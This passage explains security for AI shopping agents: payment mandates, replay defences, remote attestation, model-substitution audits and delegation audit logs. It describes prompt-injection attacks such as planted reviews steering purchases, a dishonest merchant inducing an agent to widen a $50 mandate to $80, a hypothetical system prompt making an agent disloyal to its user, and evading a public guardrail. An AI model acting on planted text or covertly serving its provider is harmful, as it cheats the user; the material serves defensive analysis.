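| Checks in use | Same order submitted again | Mandate moved to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Missed | Missed |
| Circumstances only | Missed | Stopped |
| Unique number only | Stopped | Missed |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped |

The verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second, so processing time is not a good reason to leave it out. The researchers chose attacks that break exactly the rules the verifier enforces, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The verifier deletes each number after a set period, 60 seconds in their main design, and rejects any mandate older than that. This works for a closed mandate that the agent signs as it pays, but not for an open mandate that Alice signed last week.

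Version 0.2 of AP2, released two months later, added defences against replay. Each closed mandate now contains a hash of the open mandate it came from, and the open mandate names the only key that may use it. These measures stop a thief, but a hijacked agent has the right key and could sign several closed mandates from one open mandate. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But AP2 relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, which is odd because the protocol otherwise treats that agent as a potential attacker. The credential provider could enforce the rule better because it sees each request to pay from Alice's card. For repeat purchases, AP2 does require a running count and total.

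Aviv and colleagues still list replay among 48 threats to version 0.2. They rate its risk at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 for a group of agents, which could use one authorisation several times at once. Both scores are just below their high-risk threshold of 7.0.

### Other ways to bind an approval

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has much the same purpose as AP2's mandates. It creates a signed record that links the user, her instructions and the resulting purchase, so that a shop or bank can check the purchase against her instructions if she disputes the payment. As with a mandate, the record's usefulness depends on the quality of the instructions she approved.

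*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that under SUDP, a custodian keeps the passwords and keys. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the custodian checks her approval and then carries out the matching operation itself. The agent never has a credential that it could use elsewhere. Under AP2, by contrast, the agent carries the payment token to the shop and, when Alice is away, signs with its own key. SUDP's drawbacks are that the custodian becomes an attractive target and must support every service the agent uses.

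*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to handle spending by several agents at once. Their company, ChainIT, sells identity and payment systems, and the paper describes its architecture. Before a payment, the system reserves the money against the user's budget and issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. If two payment agents both try to spend Alice's $425, the second can't because the first has already reserved it. An agent can pay on its own within agreed limits, but a person must biometrically approve the exact transaction if the payee is new or the sum is larger.

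SUDP's approach could also work outside payments. If Yue's email service had required her approval for each deletion, the agent could not have emptied her inbox, but more than 200 requests would probably have caused consent fatigue. A service could instead ask her to approve the hash of one complete list of messages, and it would refuse to delete anything else, though she would still have to read the list.

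### What a valid mandate does not settle

A mandate stops an agent from changing the payee or the amount after Alice has approved them, but it gives her much less protection before she approves them. For example, the two offers at $450 and $425 both satisfy an open mandate for $499.99, so an attacker who cannot alter the payment can still plant a review that steers the agent to the more expensive one. AP2 tolerates this risk and guarantees only that the mandate's conditions limit the worst outcome. A provider with a paid deal could also steer the agent to a more expensive offer within Alice's maximum.

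Under AP2, the shopping agent also has to turn the user's words into conditions. Before she leaves, the agent must repeat back what it understood, and she must confirm it. "Get me a new part for the dishwasher" does not name a model, a maximum price or a shop. If the agent guesses these details and she confirms them, the mandate proves that she approved the guess. Aviv and colleagues warn that an agent may guess instead of asking, and end up with a broader mandate than the user wanted.

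Aviv and colleagues tried a more deliberate version on a test system they had built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. A user asked for one camera at no more than $50. A dishonest merchant used its product information to convince the agent that it needed room above the agreed price, and a faulty update had weakened the component that should have flagged this. The resulting mandate allowed $80 and did not restrict who could receive the money. The approval screen described the extra $30 as headroom for checkout, and the user agreed. The merchant then charged $80, and every signature was valid. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often real users would be deceived by it.

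In that case the screen did show the higher figure. A worse failure occurs when the screen shows one thing and the system signs another. In an example from AP2's documentation on authorisation, an agent requests approval to buy a $150 rabbit. The request contains the text for the confirmation screen, "USD 150.00", and separately the mandates, where the amount is 15000 cents. If the software that displays the request did not check that the two amounts match, a hijacked agent could make them differ. AP2 requires the screen to show the user what she is signing, so this would be a fault in the implementation, but no signature check would reveal it.

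Aviv and colleagues recommend fixed rules outside the model to catch such errors. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and make clear when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. It should reject any amount above the user's own limit, whatever reason the merchant gives. These measures are sensible, but they require an accurate record of the user's limit from before the agent starts to interpret it. They matter more because AP2 intends mandates to serve as evidence in disputes. If a misleading screen leads Alice to approve $80, her valid approval may count against her.

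### Keeping instructions apart from data

Some researchers try to stop the hijacking itself by changing how the agent handles text. Software outside the model labels each piece of information with its source and controls what that information may affect. One common arrangement uses two models. The first reads only Alice's request and plans the steps. The second reads web pages and extracts facts such as prices, but cannot call any tools. Ordinary code passes the facts into the plan. A paragraph in a review can then supply a wrong fact, but it cannot add a step, such as buying a different product.

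*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* expresses the principle as a distinction between informing a decision and authorising it. A trusted directory may help an agent find the right recipient for a report, but it cannot authorise sending the report to anyone else. ToolFence, one of the systems in the survey, checks where the sensitive values in a request came from. With a check like this, a shop's page could supply an item's price, but the payee would have to come from the list Alice approved.

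This protection has drawbacks. Developers have to label sources correctly and decide when information from an untrusted page may affect an action. A rigid plan also works poorly when something unexpected happens, such as a shop requiring a new step at checkout. And shopping depends on untrusted information, because the agent must choose between sellers using what they and their reviewers have written. A false review can still make a bad product look good to the agent, as it can to a human shopper.

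## Proving what software and model are running

Keeping instructions apart from data protects Alice only if her provider runs the software that does it. Without further evidence, she and the shop have to trust the provider on this. A valid signature from provider.example does not prove it, because the program or model behind the key may have changed. Remote attestation lets outsiders check what software a machine has loaded. The machine's hardware signs evidence of that software with a key that the provider cannot access.

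### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which engineers often cite as RFC 9334, sets out the standard vocabulary. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, in this case the provider's server running Alice's agent. The verifier examines the evidence. The relying party, here the shop, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to honour a request. A large shop could run its own verifier.

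The server needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the rest of the machine's software, including its operating system, cannot read or change. One exchange could work like this:

1. The server loads the agent's program into the TEE, and the hardware computes m, a hash of the code.
2. The agent creates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
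4. The hardware signs the three values together: evidence = Sign(nonce, m, agent's public key).
5. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the hardware's manufacturer, confirms the nonce, and compares m with the published hash of the approved program.
6. The agent signs Alice's order with its private key, and the shop checks that signature with the public key from the evidence.

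Each element blocks a different kind of cheating:

| Element | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hardware's signature | The provider makes up evidence on an ordinary computer |
| Nonce | The provider reuses evidence from before it changed the software |
| Hash of the code | The provider or an intruder alters the program unnoticed |
| Agent's public key | The provider shows evidence from a clean machine while an altered one places the order |
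| Published hash | The provider passes off an altered program as the approved one |

The nonce proves that the hardware signed the evidence recently. But the hardware hashed the program when the program was loaded, so the evidence may not reveal an attack that changes the program's memory later. Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to attack the secure hardware.

The result can reach the shop in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the agent gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to each shop. In the background-check model, the shop forwards the agent's evidence to a verifier it trusts. The passport model suits an agent that visits dozens of shops, because each shop needs to understand only the verifier's result, not the evidence from every type of hardware. An identity system can also request attestation before it issues the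 agent's credential.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes putting the evidence in the ID token. The token must name the agent's model in the `agent_model` field and should include signed evidence in the `agent_attestation` field. The model's name is only text, so a shop that reads it without checking the evidence has no proof that the agent runs that model.

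### Which parts of an agent the hash covers

An agent's behaviour depends on its program, its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), its model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and the tools that connect it to the outside world. If the hash covers only the program, the provider can change everything else without changing the hash.

| Layer | What a system can hash | What can still vary |
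|---|---|---|
| Agent code | The program and the operating system under it | The data that the program reads |
| System prompt | The exact text | Web pages and messages that the model reads later |
| Model weights | The files that the server loads | Weights on another company's servers |
| Tools | Code that runs inside the same TEE | Outside services, such as a shop's search page |

Several research designs combine these layers. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a single measurement covers the weights, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the program that runs the model. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup, which avoids rereading a huge file for every request. It then ties each output to that hash, the inputs and the system prompt.

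*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also covers tools. Before an agent runs, a monitor checks that the model is the approved one, that nobody has replaced a tool, and that the hash of the system prompt matches. So far this is only a simulation, in which one program compares the values without any signed evidence from hardware. The monitor does not run a new check on agents that receive the request later, so the payment agent in Alice's delegation chain could have changed unnoticed.

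Tools are the hardest layer to cover because other companies run many of them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes an agent whose model, local memory, credentials and rules for using tools sit inside one TEE. Outside services and storage are only partly covered or not covered at all. Attestation could show that the agent's code requested prices from a marketplace, but not that the prices it received were accurate.

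Speed is no longer a major obstacle. Early TEEs worked only on ordinary processors, which are too slow for large models, but newer graphics chips also have them. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attested common language model operations on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip with less than 11% overhead.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is an example of a large deployment. It handles requests that are too demanding for the user's device. Apple launched it in 2024 on Apple chips, and in June 2026 extended it to Google's data centres with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to opening every component to outside inspection, from the firmware through the operating systems to the application code, and to publishing all the binaries, the compiled programs that the servers run. Apple devices trust only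 software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on at least two independent hardware vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

These measures cover the code layer thoroughly, but Apple's announcement does not mention system prompts or model weights. The service is meant to keep users' data private, not to prove how a model behaves. The checks run between Apple's servers and the user's device, so they would give Alice some assurance about her assistant but give a shop none.

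Outsiders can also find it hard to learn what the published programs do. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the service before it expanded to Google. They found that the binaries were opaque and that nobody outside Apple could rebuild them from source code. Apple offered no interface for independent tests of the model, so the researchers reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices to send their own queries.

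### When another company runs the model

Many agent providers send each request to a model maker's servers. The provider's hardware can attest the agent's code but not the model, because it has no access to the weights.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system of this kind in which an OpenClaw agent runs in an Amazon TEE and calls OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an external API. The system is meant to let a developer prove that a public safety filter, or guardrail, checked a reply, without revealing how the agent works. The hardware measures an open-source wrapper that contains the guardrail, but not the private agent that the developer then loads.

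The wrapper's code specifies which outside services it may call and can check their certificates. A user can therefore confirm that the request went to OpenAI's real API, but has to trust OpenAI about which model answered.

The guardrail and the agent's replies took 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE, and the machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. The system detected every forgery in the researchers' tests, including altered guardrail code and altered replies. But the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material. A dishonest developer could also study the public filter and learn to get past it, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety.

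*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, and all nine gave their models dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering requests was the one in the safety documents. Only two published a central list showing which exact version each general name currently refers to. That version can change while the name stays the same, as when DeepSeek replaced the model behind `deepseek-chat` several times.

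A better arrangement would need attestation at both companies. The model maker's servers would produce their own evidence, and the agent's measured code would check it before sending them Alice's request. Forough and colleagues list this kind of compound attestation across chains of agents as an open problem.

### Where the published hash comes from

A verifier needs a trustworthy source for the hash it expects. For model weights, the developer can provide one by signing a hash of the weights on release, so that anyone who later downloads a copy can check that nobody has altered it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends repeating the check whenever the model passes from one organisation to another, and refusing to run unsigned copies. If a company trains the model further, the signed record for the new version should identify the version it started from. A watermark,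 a detectable pattern in a model's output, is a poor substitute because it cannot stop an altered model from running, and further training can often remove it.

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and the smaller copy's hash no longer matches the original's. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by compressing the model inside a TEE. The hardware then signs a statement that the new hash belongs to a compressed copy of the original, and the developer does not have to reveal either set of weights.

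For programs, the equivalent record is build provenance, a signed account of which source code and tools produced a binary. It is most convincing when the build is reproducible, because anyone can then compile the same source code and check that the hash matches. Schnabl and colleagues publish their build scripts for this purpose. Dittmar and colleagues could not do this check for Apple's service.

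A dishonest provider might still give Alice one "approved" hash and a regulator another. A transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but not quietly rewrite, prevents this if both consult it. In the grant-evaluation design, the agency signs a list of approved hashes and records the list in the log when it adopts the policy, so it cannot later change the prompt and claim it had always used the new one.

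All these records begin with the developer or the provider, so they can expose later tampering but not something the developer built in on purpose.

### Testing a model by its answers

If a provider offers no attestation, a customer can still send questions and compare the answers with those of the model it is paying for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) tests the main methods against a provider that wants to avoid detection. The hardest substitute to detect was a quantised copy, which costs less to run but behaves almost like the original.

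| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | About 50% accuracy on quantised copies, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | Under 5% success on questions about size or quantisation, and a system prompt can make it give a false name |
| Compare samples of answers statistically | Close to chance when the provider substitutes a quantised copy for 20% of requests |
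| Compare benchmark scores | 78.17% for one large model on a knowledge test and 77.84% for its quantised copy |
| Compare the probabilities that the model gives each word | The strongest evidence, but many providers withhold the numbers, and they vary with hardware and software |

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider, and recommended trusted execution environments (TEEs). In their trial, a TEE reduced the output of a busy server by less than 3%.

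Later tests are much better at telling different models apart. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, are providing the model they advertise. The method works because language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, each model picks some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models.

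1. The auditor picks five simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as letters, numbers or colours.
2. It asks each question 1,000 times through a trusted source, usually the model maker's own interface, and stores how often each answer occurs.
3. It asks the relay each question 50 times.
4. For each question j, a chi-squared test gives pⱼ, the approximate probability of a difference at least this large if both services gave answers in the same proportions.
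5. The auditor combines the five results: T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and p = ½ − arctan(T)/π. If p is 0.05 or less, the relay fails.

With this formula, one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. For example, if four of five questions each give pⱼ = 0.5, they add nothing to T. If the fifth gives 0.001, T is about 63.7 and p is about 0.005, so the relay fails.

Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models. For the four they studied most closely, the method reached the right verdict in more than 99.5% of audits, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. But that average includes 15 dishonest relays for every honest one, so it is a poor measure of how often the method flags honest relays. The 0.05 threshold allows about one honest relay in twenty to fail the test.

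False alarms are far more common if the relay runs the right model with different settings. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in a particular data format, DeepSeek's model passed as itself in at most 1% of audits. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time. Alice can't use this test on her shopping agent because the agent's system prompt would distort the answers, but her provider could use it to check a relay.

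None of the 16 models was a quantised copy of another, so the study does not show that the method would detect quantised substitutes, which defeated most of Cai and colleagues' tests. A relay could also evade detection by recognising the five questions and answering them with the genuine model. The auditor usually compares the relay with the model maker's own service, so the test cannot show whether that service runs the model described in the maker's safety documents.

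A provider can also cheat without changing the model, by making it do less reasoning than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit for this without a trusted reference.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Inference is running a trained model to get an answer. A provider can use a cryptographic proof of inference to show, without relying on special hardware or statistics, that an answer came from particular weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then generates a proof that a computation with those weights produced the answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

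The proof must be tied to the right weights, or a provider could run a cheap model, prove that computation correctly, and present the proof as evidence that it ran an expensive one. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes how to prevent this for reward models, which score the answers of other models. The provider commits to the weights as mathematical functions. The auditor receives the functions' values at certain points, each with a short proof that it matches the commitment. To tie the proof to other weights, the provider would have to break the underlying cryptography. A sound proof system therefore has a negligible error rate, while a statistical test allows a certain share of false alarms.

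The drawback is the overhead of generating the proofs, which Cai and colleagues described as substantial for large language models. Schnabl and colleagues considered the method orders of magnitude slower than their own. Both assessments date from 2025, and neither includes a price per answer. A shopping agent may call its model dozens of times for one purchase and would need a proof for each call, so TEEs look like the more practical choice for now.

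Some cryptographic proofs are about a program rather than an answer. They can show, for example, that the program's code has a certain safety property. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that such a proof is not linked to a running machine. Even if the code has the property, the agent Alice is using may be running different code.

### A matching hash and a disloyal agent

Suppose Alice's provider attests every layer, and every hash matches its published value. The system prompt could still say "prefer our partner's offers when they are within the user's budget". The agent would then buy the item at the partner's price of $450 instead of $425, and the attestation would correctly show that the approved agent had done so.

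If the provider publishes the prompt, somebody may notice that line. If the prompt is secret, nobody can learn what it contains from its hash. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that an agent with secret code can prove that a certain program ran, but attestation alone cannot prove that the program deserves trust. Publishing the weights would help less than publishing the prompt, because nobody can spot a preference for one seller by reading billions of numbers, and training can hide such a loyalty. The hash also stays the same when a malicious review hijacks the agent, because the agent receives the attack as ordinary data.

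The hash is still valuable because it can connect Alice's agent to a test of how that agent behaves. Without it, a provider could submit a loyal version for testing and run a different one for customers. Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype of this connection:

1. The model's developer and an independent auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE. The developer sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test questions and the program that marks the answers. Neither can see the other's files.
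2. The TEE runs the test. The hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hashes of the test files and the score, and the statement goes into a transparency log.
3. When a customer wants to use the model, another TEE loads it and refuses to continue if its hash differs from the one in the log.
4. Each reply comes with signed evidence that links the model, the customer's question, the reply and the score.

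The prototype ran a small, quantised version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on a graphics chip. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the figures for ordinary processors without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with TEEs to reduce the overhead to about five times. PAL*M, a later system from Chantasantitam and colleagues, can already attest both evaluations and chat sessions on such chips.

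The mechanism therefore exists, but nobody appears to have used it to test loyalty. Schnabl and colleagues measured general knowledge, the quality of summaries and the rate of toxic replies. An agent could do well on all three and still favour its provider's partners. A useful test for Alice would give the agent shopping tasks in which its provider could gain at her expense, and record what it bought. The test would also have to cover the whole agent, because testing the model alone would miss the line in the system prompt.

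*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes another way to examine secret code. A language model inside a TEE checks the code for backdoors and other weaknesses and produces a score tied to the code's hash. The owner doesn't have to publish the code, but customers depend on the model's assessment.

Any such result applies only to the exact version the auditor examined. If the provider corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt, the hash changes and the old score no longer applies. Repeating a full evaluation after every small edit would be expensive. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring disclosure or a new evaluation only after certain events, such as a new capability, a measurable change in behaviour or the replacement of a component. Under such a rule, the provider would not have to repeat the evaluation after correcting the spelling mistake, but the rule would have to catch an equally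 short edit that tells the agent to favour a seller.

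## Audit records and what they reveal about the user

Attestation can show which version of an agent was running when an order was placed, but not what the agent did. Suppose Alice tells her agent to buy a dishwasher part for under $500, and only from a seller who will take it back if it doesn't fit. Her agent passes the search to the comparison agent at compare.example, which passes the purchase to the payment agent at pay.example. The part doesn't fit, and the shop refuses to take it back because the $425 offer was a final sale.

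Alice cannot tell who made the mistake. Her agent may have dropped the condition about returns, one of the other two agents may have ignored it, or the shop may have described the offer wrongly. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket after her agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all handle the request.

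### Logs and audits

Every company in the chain probably has a log already. The shop's log shows an order accepted at 2.14 a.m., and pay.example's log shows a payment of $425. Both entries can be accurate but useless to Alice, because nothing connects them to her instruction.

A log is a list of events that a system's operator keeps, mostly for its own purposes. In an audit, someone compares records from all the parties to decide whether what happened matched what the user wanted and had authorised. For Alice's order, an auditor would need:

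- her instruction in her own words, and anything she approved later;
- each handover from one agent to the next, with the conditions that went with it;
- the permissions in force at 2.14, which may have changed during the night;
- the order as the shop received it, including the terms of sale;
- evidence that nobody has altered or backdated any of this.

### Four kinds of record

Kühlewind works at Ericsson, and Birkholz also co-wrote the standard architecture for remote attestation. They propose that each participant should record its own part of the work, so that no single company controls the whole history. Their draft defines four kinds of record:

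| Record | What it would contain for Alice's order |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Her instruction, the agent's replies, and anything she approved or refused |
| Delegation | Which agent passed authority to which, with the scope and conditions |
| Authorisation transition | The permission before and after each change, and the cause of the change |
| Action | The order, at the point where it took effect |

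A shared trace identifier links the records. It travels with every request, either in a web header or inside the access token, along with a reference to the event that came before. The record of the order might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-31",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f2c",
  "parent_id": "del-30",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T02:14:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "payment-agent" },
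  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "customer-48213" },
  "action": {
    "target": "orders.shop.example",
    "operation": "create_order"
  },
  "delegation_chain": [
    "customer-48213", "shopping-agent", "price-agent", "payment-agent"
  ]
}
```

`del-30` is the record in which the comparison agent delegated the purchase. The chain at the end is a plain list for tracing, and the signed version stays in the access token. The field names are placeholders, since Kühlewind and Birkholz have not settled on a format. Their sample, for a calendar entry, has no field for price or terms of sale. The shop's record would also need those terms, or a hash of the full order, to be useful in Alice's dispute.

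An auditor could then work through the case as follows:

1. She collects every record marked `trace-7f2c` from Alice's app, the three agents and the shop.
2. She follows the parent references to put the records in order.
3. She replays the changes in authorisation up to 2.14, to see what each agent could do at that moment.
4. She compares the conditions at each step with Alice's instruction.

If Alice's agent passed on the condition about returns but the comparison agent's delegation record lacks it, compare.example lost the condition. If the condition reached the payment agent and the shop's listing promised returns, the shop is at fault. The law determines who has to compensate Alice. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend the records for use after the event, so the records would not have stopped the purchase.

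### Who keeps the records

Alice's app records the conversation, each agent records its actions and delegations, and the shop records the request it received. The shop's record is especially valuable because it shows the request as it arrived, even if the agent later reports it differently. An auditing service converts the records to a common format and signs them, and they go into an audit store.

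The draft is not entirely consistent about who may run these services. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that accountability requires an auditing service independent of the agent, because a third party has little reason to accept an agent's record of itself. But they also allow a provider to record its own agent, or to keep its own store and send copies to the agents it deals with. Exchanging copies is cheaper and gives some protection. If compare.example has a copy of the delegation it received, Alice's provider cannot secretly rewrite its own copy, though the two companies could still agree on a false version.

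A record can also include attestation evidence, or a reference to it, which connects the entry to the software that was running at the time. This evidence ranges from weak, when the agent signs its own statement, to strong, when the hardware signs it. If no evidence is available, the record can note that too, so the auditor knows to treat the entry with more caution.

Transparency receipts deal with later tampering. The auditing service sends the signed record, or only its hash, to a transparency log, and the log's operator returns a receipt. These logs usually arrange hashes in a tree. If hᵢ is the hash of record i, a log with four records would compute:

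h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)  
h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)  
root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The operator signs the root. If Alice's order is record 3, its receipt contains h₄, h₁₂ and the signed root. An auditor hashes the record, combines the result with h₄ and then with h₁₂, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. If anyone has changed even one character of the record, the two won't match. Receipts stay short even for large logs, since each receipt for a log of a million records needs only about twenty hashes. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people. Where that is a serious risk, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering each record with several logs and checking that they agree.

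### What a dishonest provider can leave out

A receipt protects a record against later changes, but the record may have been false or incomplete from the start. Alice's provider usually runs the app in which she types her instruction. The provider could omit the condition about returns from the interaction record, register that version and obtain a valid receipt. Alice would be safer if her own device signed the instruction and kept a copy. The draft allows this, since it expects users to issue their instructions in a form that others can verify.

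A provider can most easily omit events that no other record mentions. For example, an agent might ignore a $425 offer because its provider has a deal with a seller at $450. The provider could leave out the visit to the cheaper shop. That shop may have its own entry for the visit, but an auditor would have no reason to ask for it. The deal need not appear in any record either. The order would be harder to hide because the shop that sold the item has its own record. Deleting a delegation record is also risky, since later records refer to it and the gap would show.

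A provider can also gain by delaying registration. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered in the log before they leave the provider's systems, "or as soon as network conditions permit". A provider that uses this exception freely can wait to see whether the customer complains before deciding what to register. A receipt issued several days after the order is therefore much weaker evidence than one issued in the same minute.

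Some steps may leave no usable trail. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains where one step uses cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. An agent that logs in with Alice's password causes the same problem.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. They also exclude the alignment of the model behind the agent. An honest and complete set of records could show that an agent saw a better offer and passed it over, but might not show why.

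### The proposal at the IETF

The architecture is an individual draft with no formal standing. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a working group to define common record formats and a way to carry the trace information between companies (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the public history of the request gives no reason.

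The IETF did hold the session in November, at its San Francisco meeting. It was a "birds of a feather" session, a first discussion that may or may not lead to a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour to debate what a group should cover. As of early December, neither minutes nor a decision on a working group seems to be public. The September version of the draft still lists the record formats as possible future work, so providers and shops have no agreed standard to adopt.

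### What the records show about Alice

Audit records can help protect privacy. For example, they could show Alice which companies received her home address. But they are also a detailed new collection of information about her.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, illustrates the problem with a flight search. Knowing only that a person visited several airline websites reveals little about her. Her instruction to the agent could reveal that she has a particular medical condition, can't pay more than a certain amount, and is going to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. Flanagan observes that nobody involved in the booking necessarily needs all of this. But the instruction is also what an auditor most needs to see in a dispute.

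Kühlewind and Birkholz recognise the danger, and want to let people register only a hash of a conversation while the text stays elsewhere. That works if the hash includes secret random data. Otherwise, anyone could hash a few thousand likely instructions, such as "find me a flight to Boston on Friday", and look for a match. Even a well-protected hash reveals that an interaction happened at a certain time.

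Removing Alice's name does not solve the problem if her records are still linkable, meaning that an observer can tell they concern the same person even without knowing who she is. If an airline, a clinic and a recruitment site all receive the identifier `customer-48213`, they can combine what they know, and one of them probably has her name. A trace identifier usually covers a single task, but one task, such as arranging a trip, may involve all three. The delegation chain also shows which agents took part, and the parent references show how they divided the work. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that companies already run similar tracing systems inside their own services, and that the data is routinely used to profile accounts and find targets for attack.

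### Ways to hide the user

Engineers have several techniques for limiting what a service learns, and each makes it harder to hold somebody responsible later:

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | What accountability it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-service identifiers | That two accounts belong to one person | Services that compare records | Services can't warn each other about a user, and an auditor needs help to join the records |
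| Selective disclosure | Facts that the service doesn't need | The service | The service has no copy of a hidden fact that later turns out to matter |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Everything except the statement proved | The service, even over many visits | Nobody can trace an abusive user unless the designers add a way to do it |
| Personhood credentials | Which person is behind an account | The service and, in stricter designs, the issuer | The service can ban an account but can't identify its owner to a court |

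**Per-service identifiers.** The company that logs Alice in can compute a different identifier for each service, for instance HMAC(k, service name), where k is a secret key that it keeps for her. The airline and the clinic then can't tell from the identifiers that they share a customer. OpenID Connect already supports such identifiers. They do little to stop the services from linking her records if she gives both the same card number or email address. The login company can still link all her identifiers.

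Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service when the services have no need to connect their records, and encrypting the trace identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. Alternatively, before a request leaves its systems, a company could replace the list of earlier agents with a code that only the company can translate back. This is a poor arrangement if Alice's dispute is with her own provider, because the provider would control the evidence against it.

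**Selective disclosure.** The issuer of a credential signs a list of hashes instead of the facts themselves:

dᵢ = H(saltᵢ ‖ nameᵢ ‖ valueᵢ)

The salt is a random number that prevents anyone from guessing the facts behind the hashes. To reveal one fact, such as her country of residence, Alice's agent sends that fact with its salt. The service recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list, and it learns nothing about the other facts. AP2's open mandates hide the other shops on Alice's list in a similar way. But the signature and the list of hashes are the same each time, so two services could use them to link her visits. Issuers can avoid this by giving her a batch of credentials that her agent uses once each.

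**Zero-knowledge proofs** let Alice's agent convince a shop that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the agent can prove that a recognised issuer signed a mandate that covers an order for $425. With selective disclosure, the agent must either show her spending limit or hide it completely, but a zero-knowledge proof can establish that the price is within the limit without revealing it. The proof can also conceal the issuer's signature, so two proofs from the same credential look unrelated. A shop might still discover the limit by raising the price in small steps until the agent can no longer produce a proof, so the agent should refuse repeated requests.

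An issuer of personhood credentials, perhaps a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives her one credential. She can use it to prove to a website that a real person is behind her account. A common design combines a zero-knowledge proof with a per-service identifier, so that each person gets only one identity on each site. This would suit a ticket seller that wants to stop one buyer from sending a thousand agents. It would not show that the holder approved a particular order, or which company runs her agent. People could also lend or sell their credentials. Personhood credentials offer much more privacy but much less accountability than Estonia's planned machine identities, which would let a shop trace an order to its owner.

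### Identity or proof of authority

Specialists disagree about how much of this information a shop should get. Flanagan argues that a service can establish an agent's authority to act without knowing who granted it. Cash sales to strangers support her argument. If Alice's agent proves that a valid mandate covers the $425 and the payment goes through, the shop needs a delivery address but has little use for Alice's name. She could also claim a refund anonymously by proving that she holds the key that signed the mandate.

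The case for knowing who the user is becomes stronger when someone may have to pursue her later. A car rental company has to recover the cost of damage, and a lender cannot collect a debt from someone it knows only by a pseudonym. Kühlewind and Birkholz require agents to pass the user's identity along the chain unless a token exchange explicitly allows a change. They also cite financial rules that require companies to be able to attribute each transaction. Flanagan herself considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, though an agent's identity doesn't have to include its user's.

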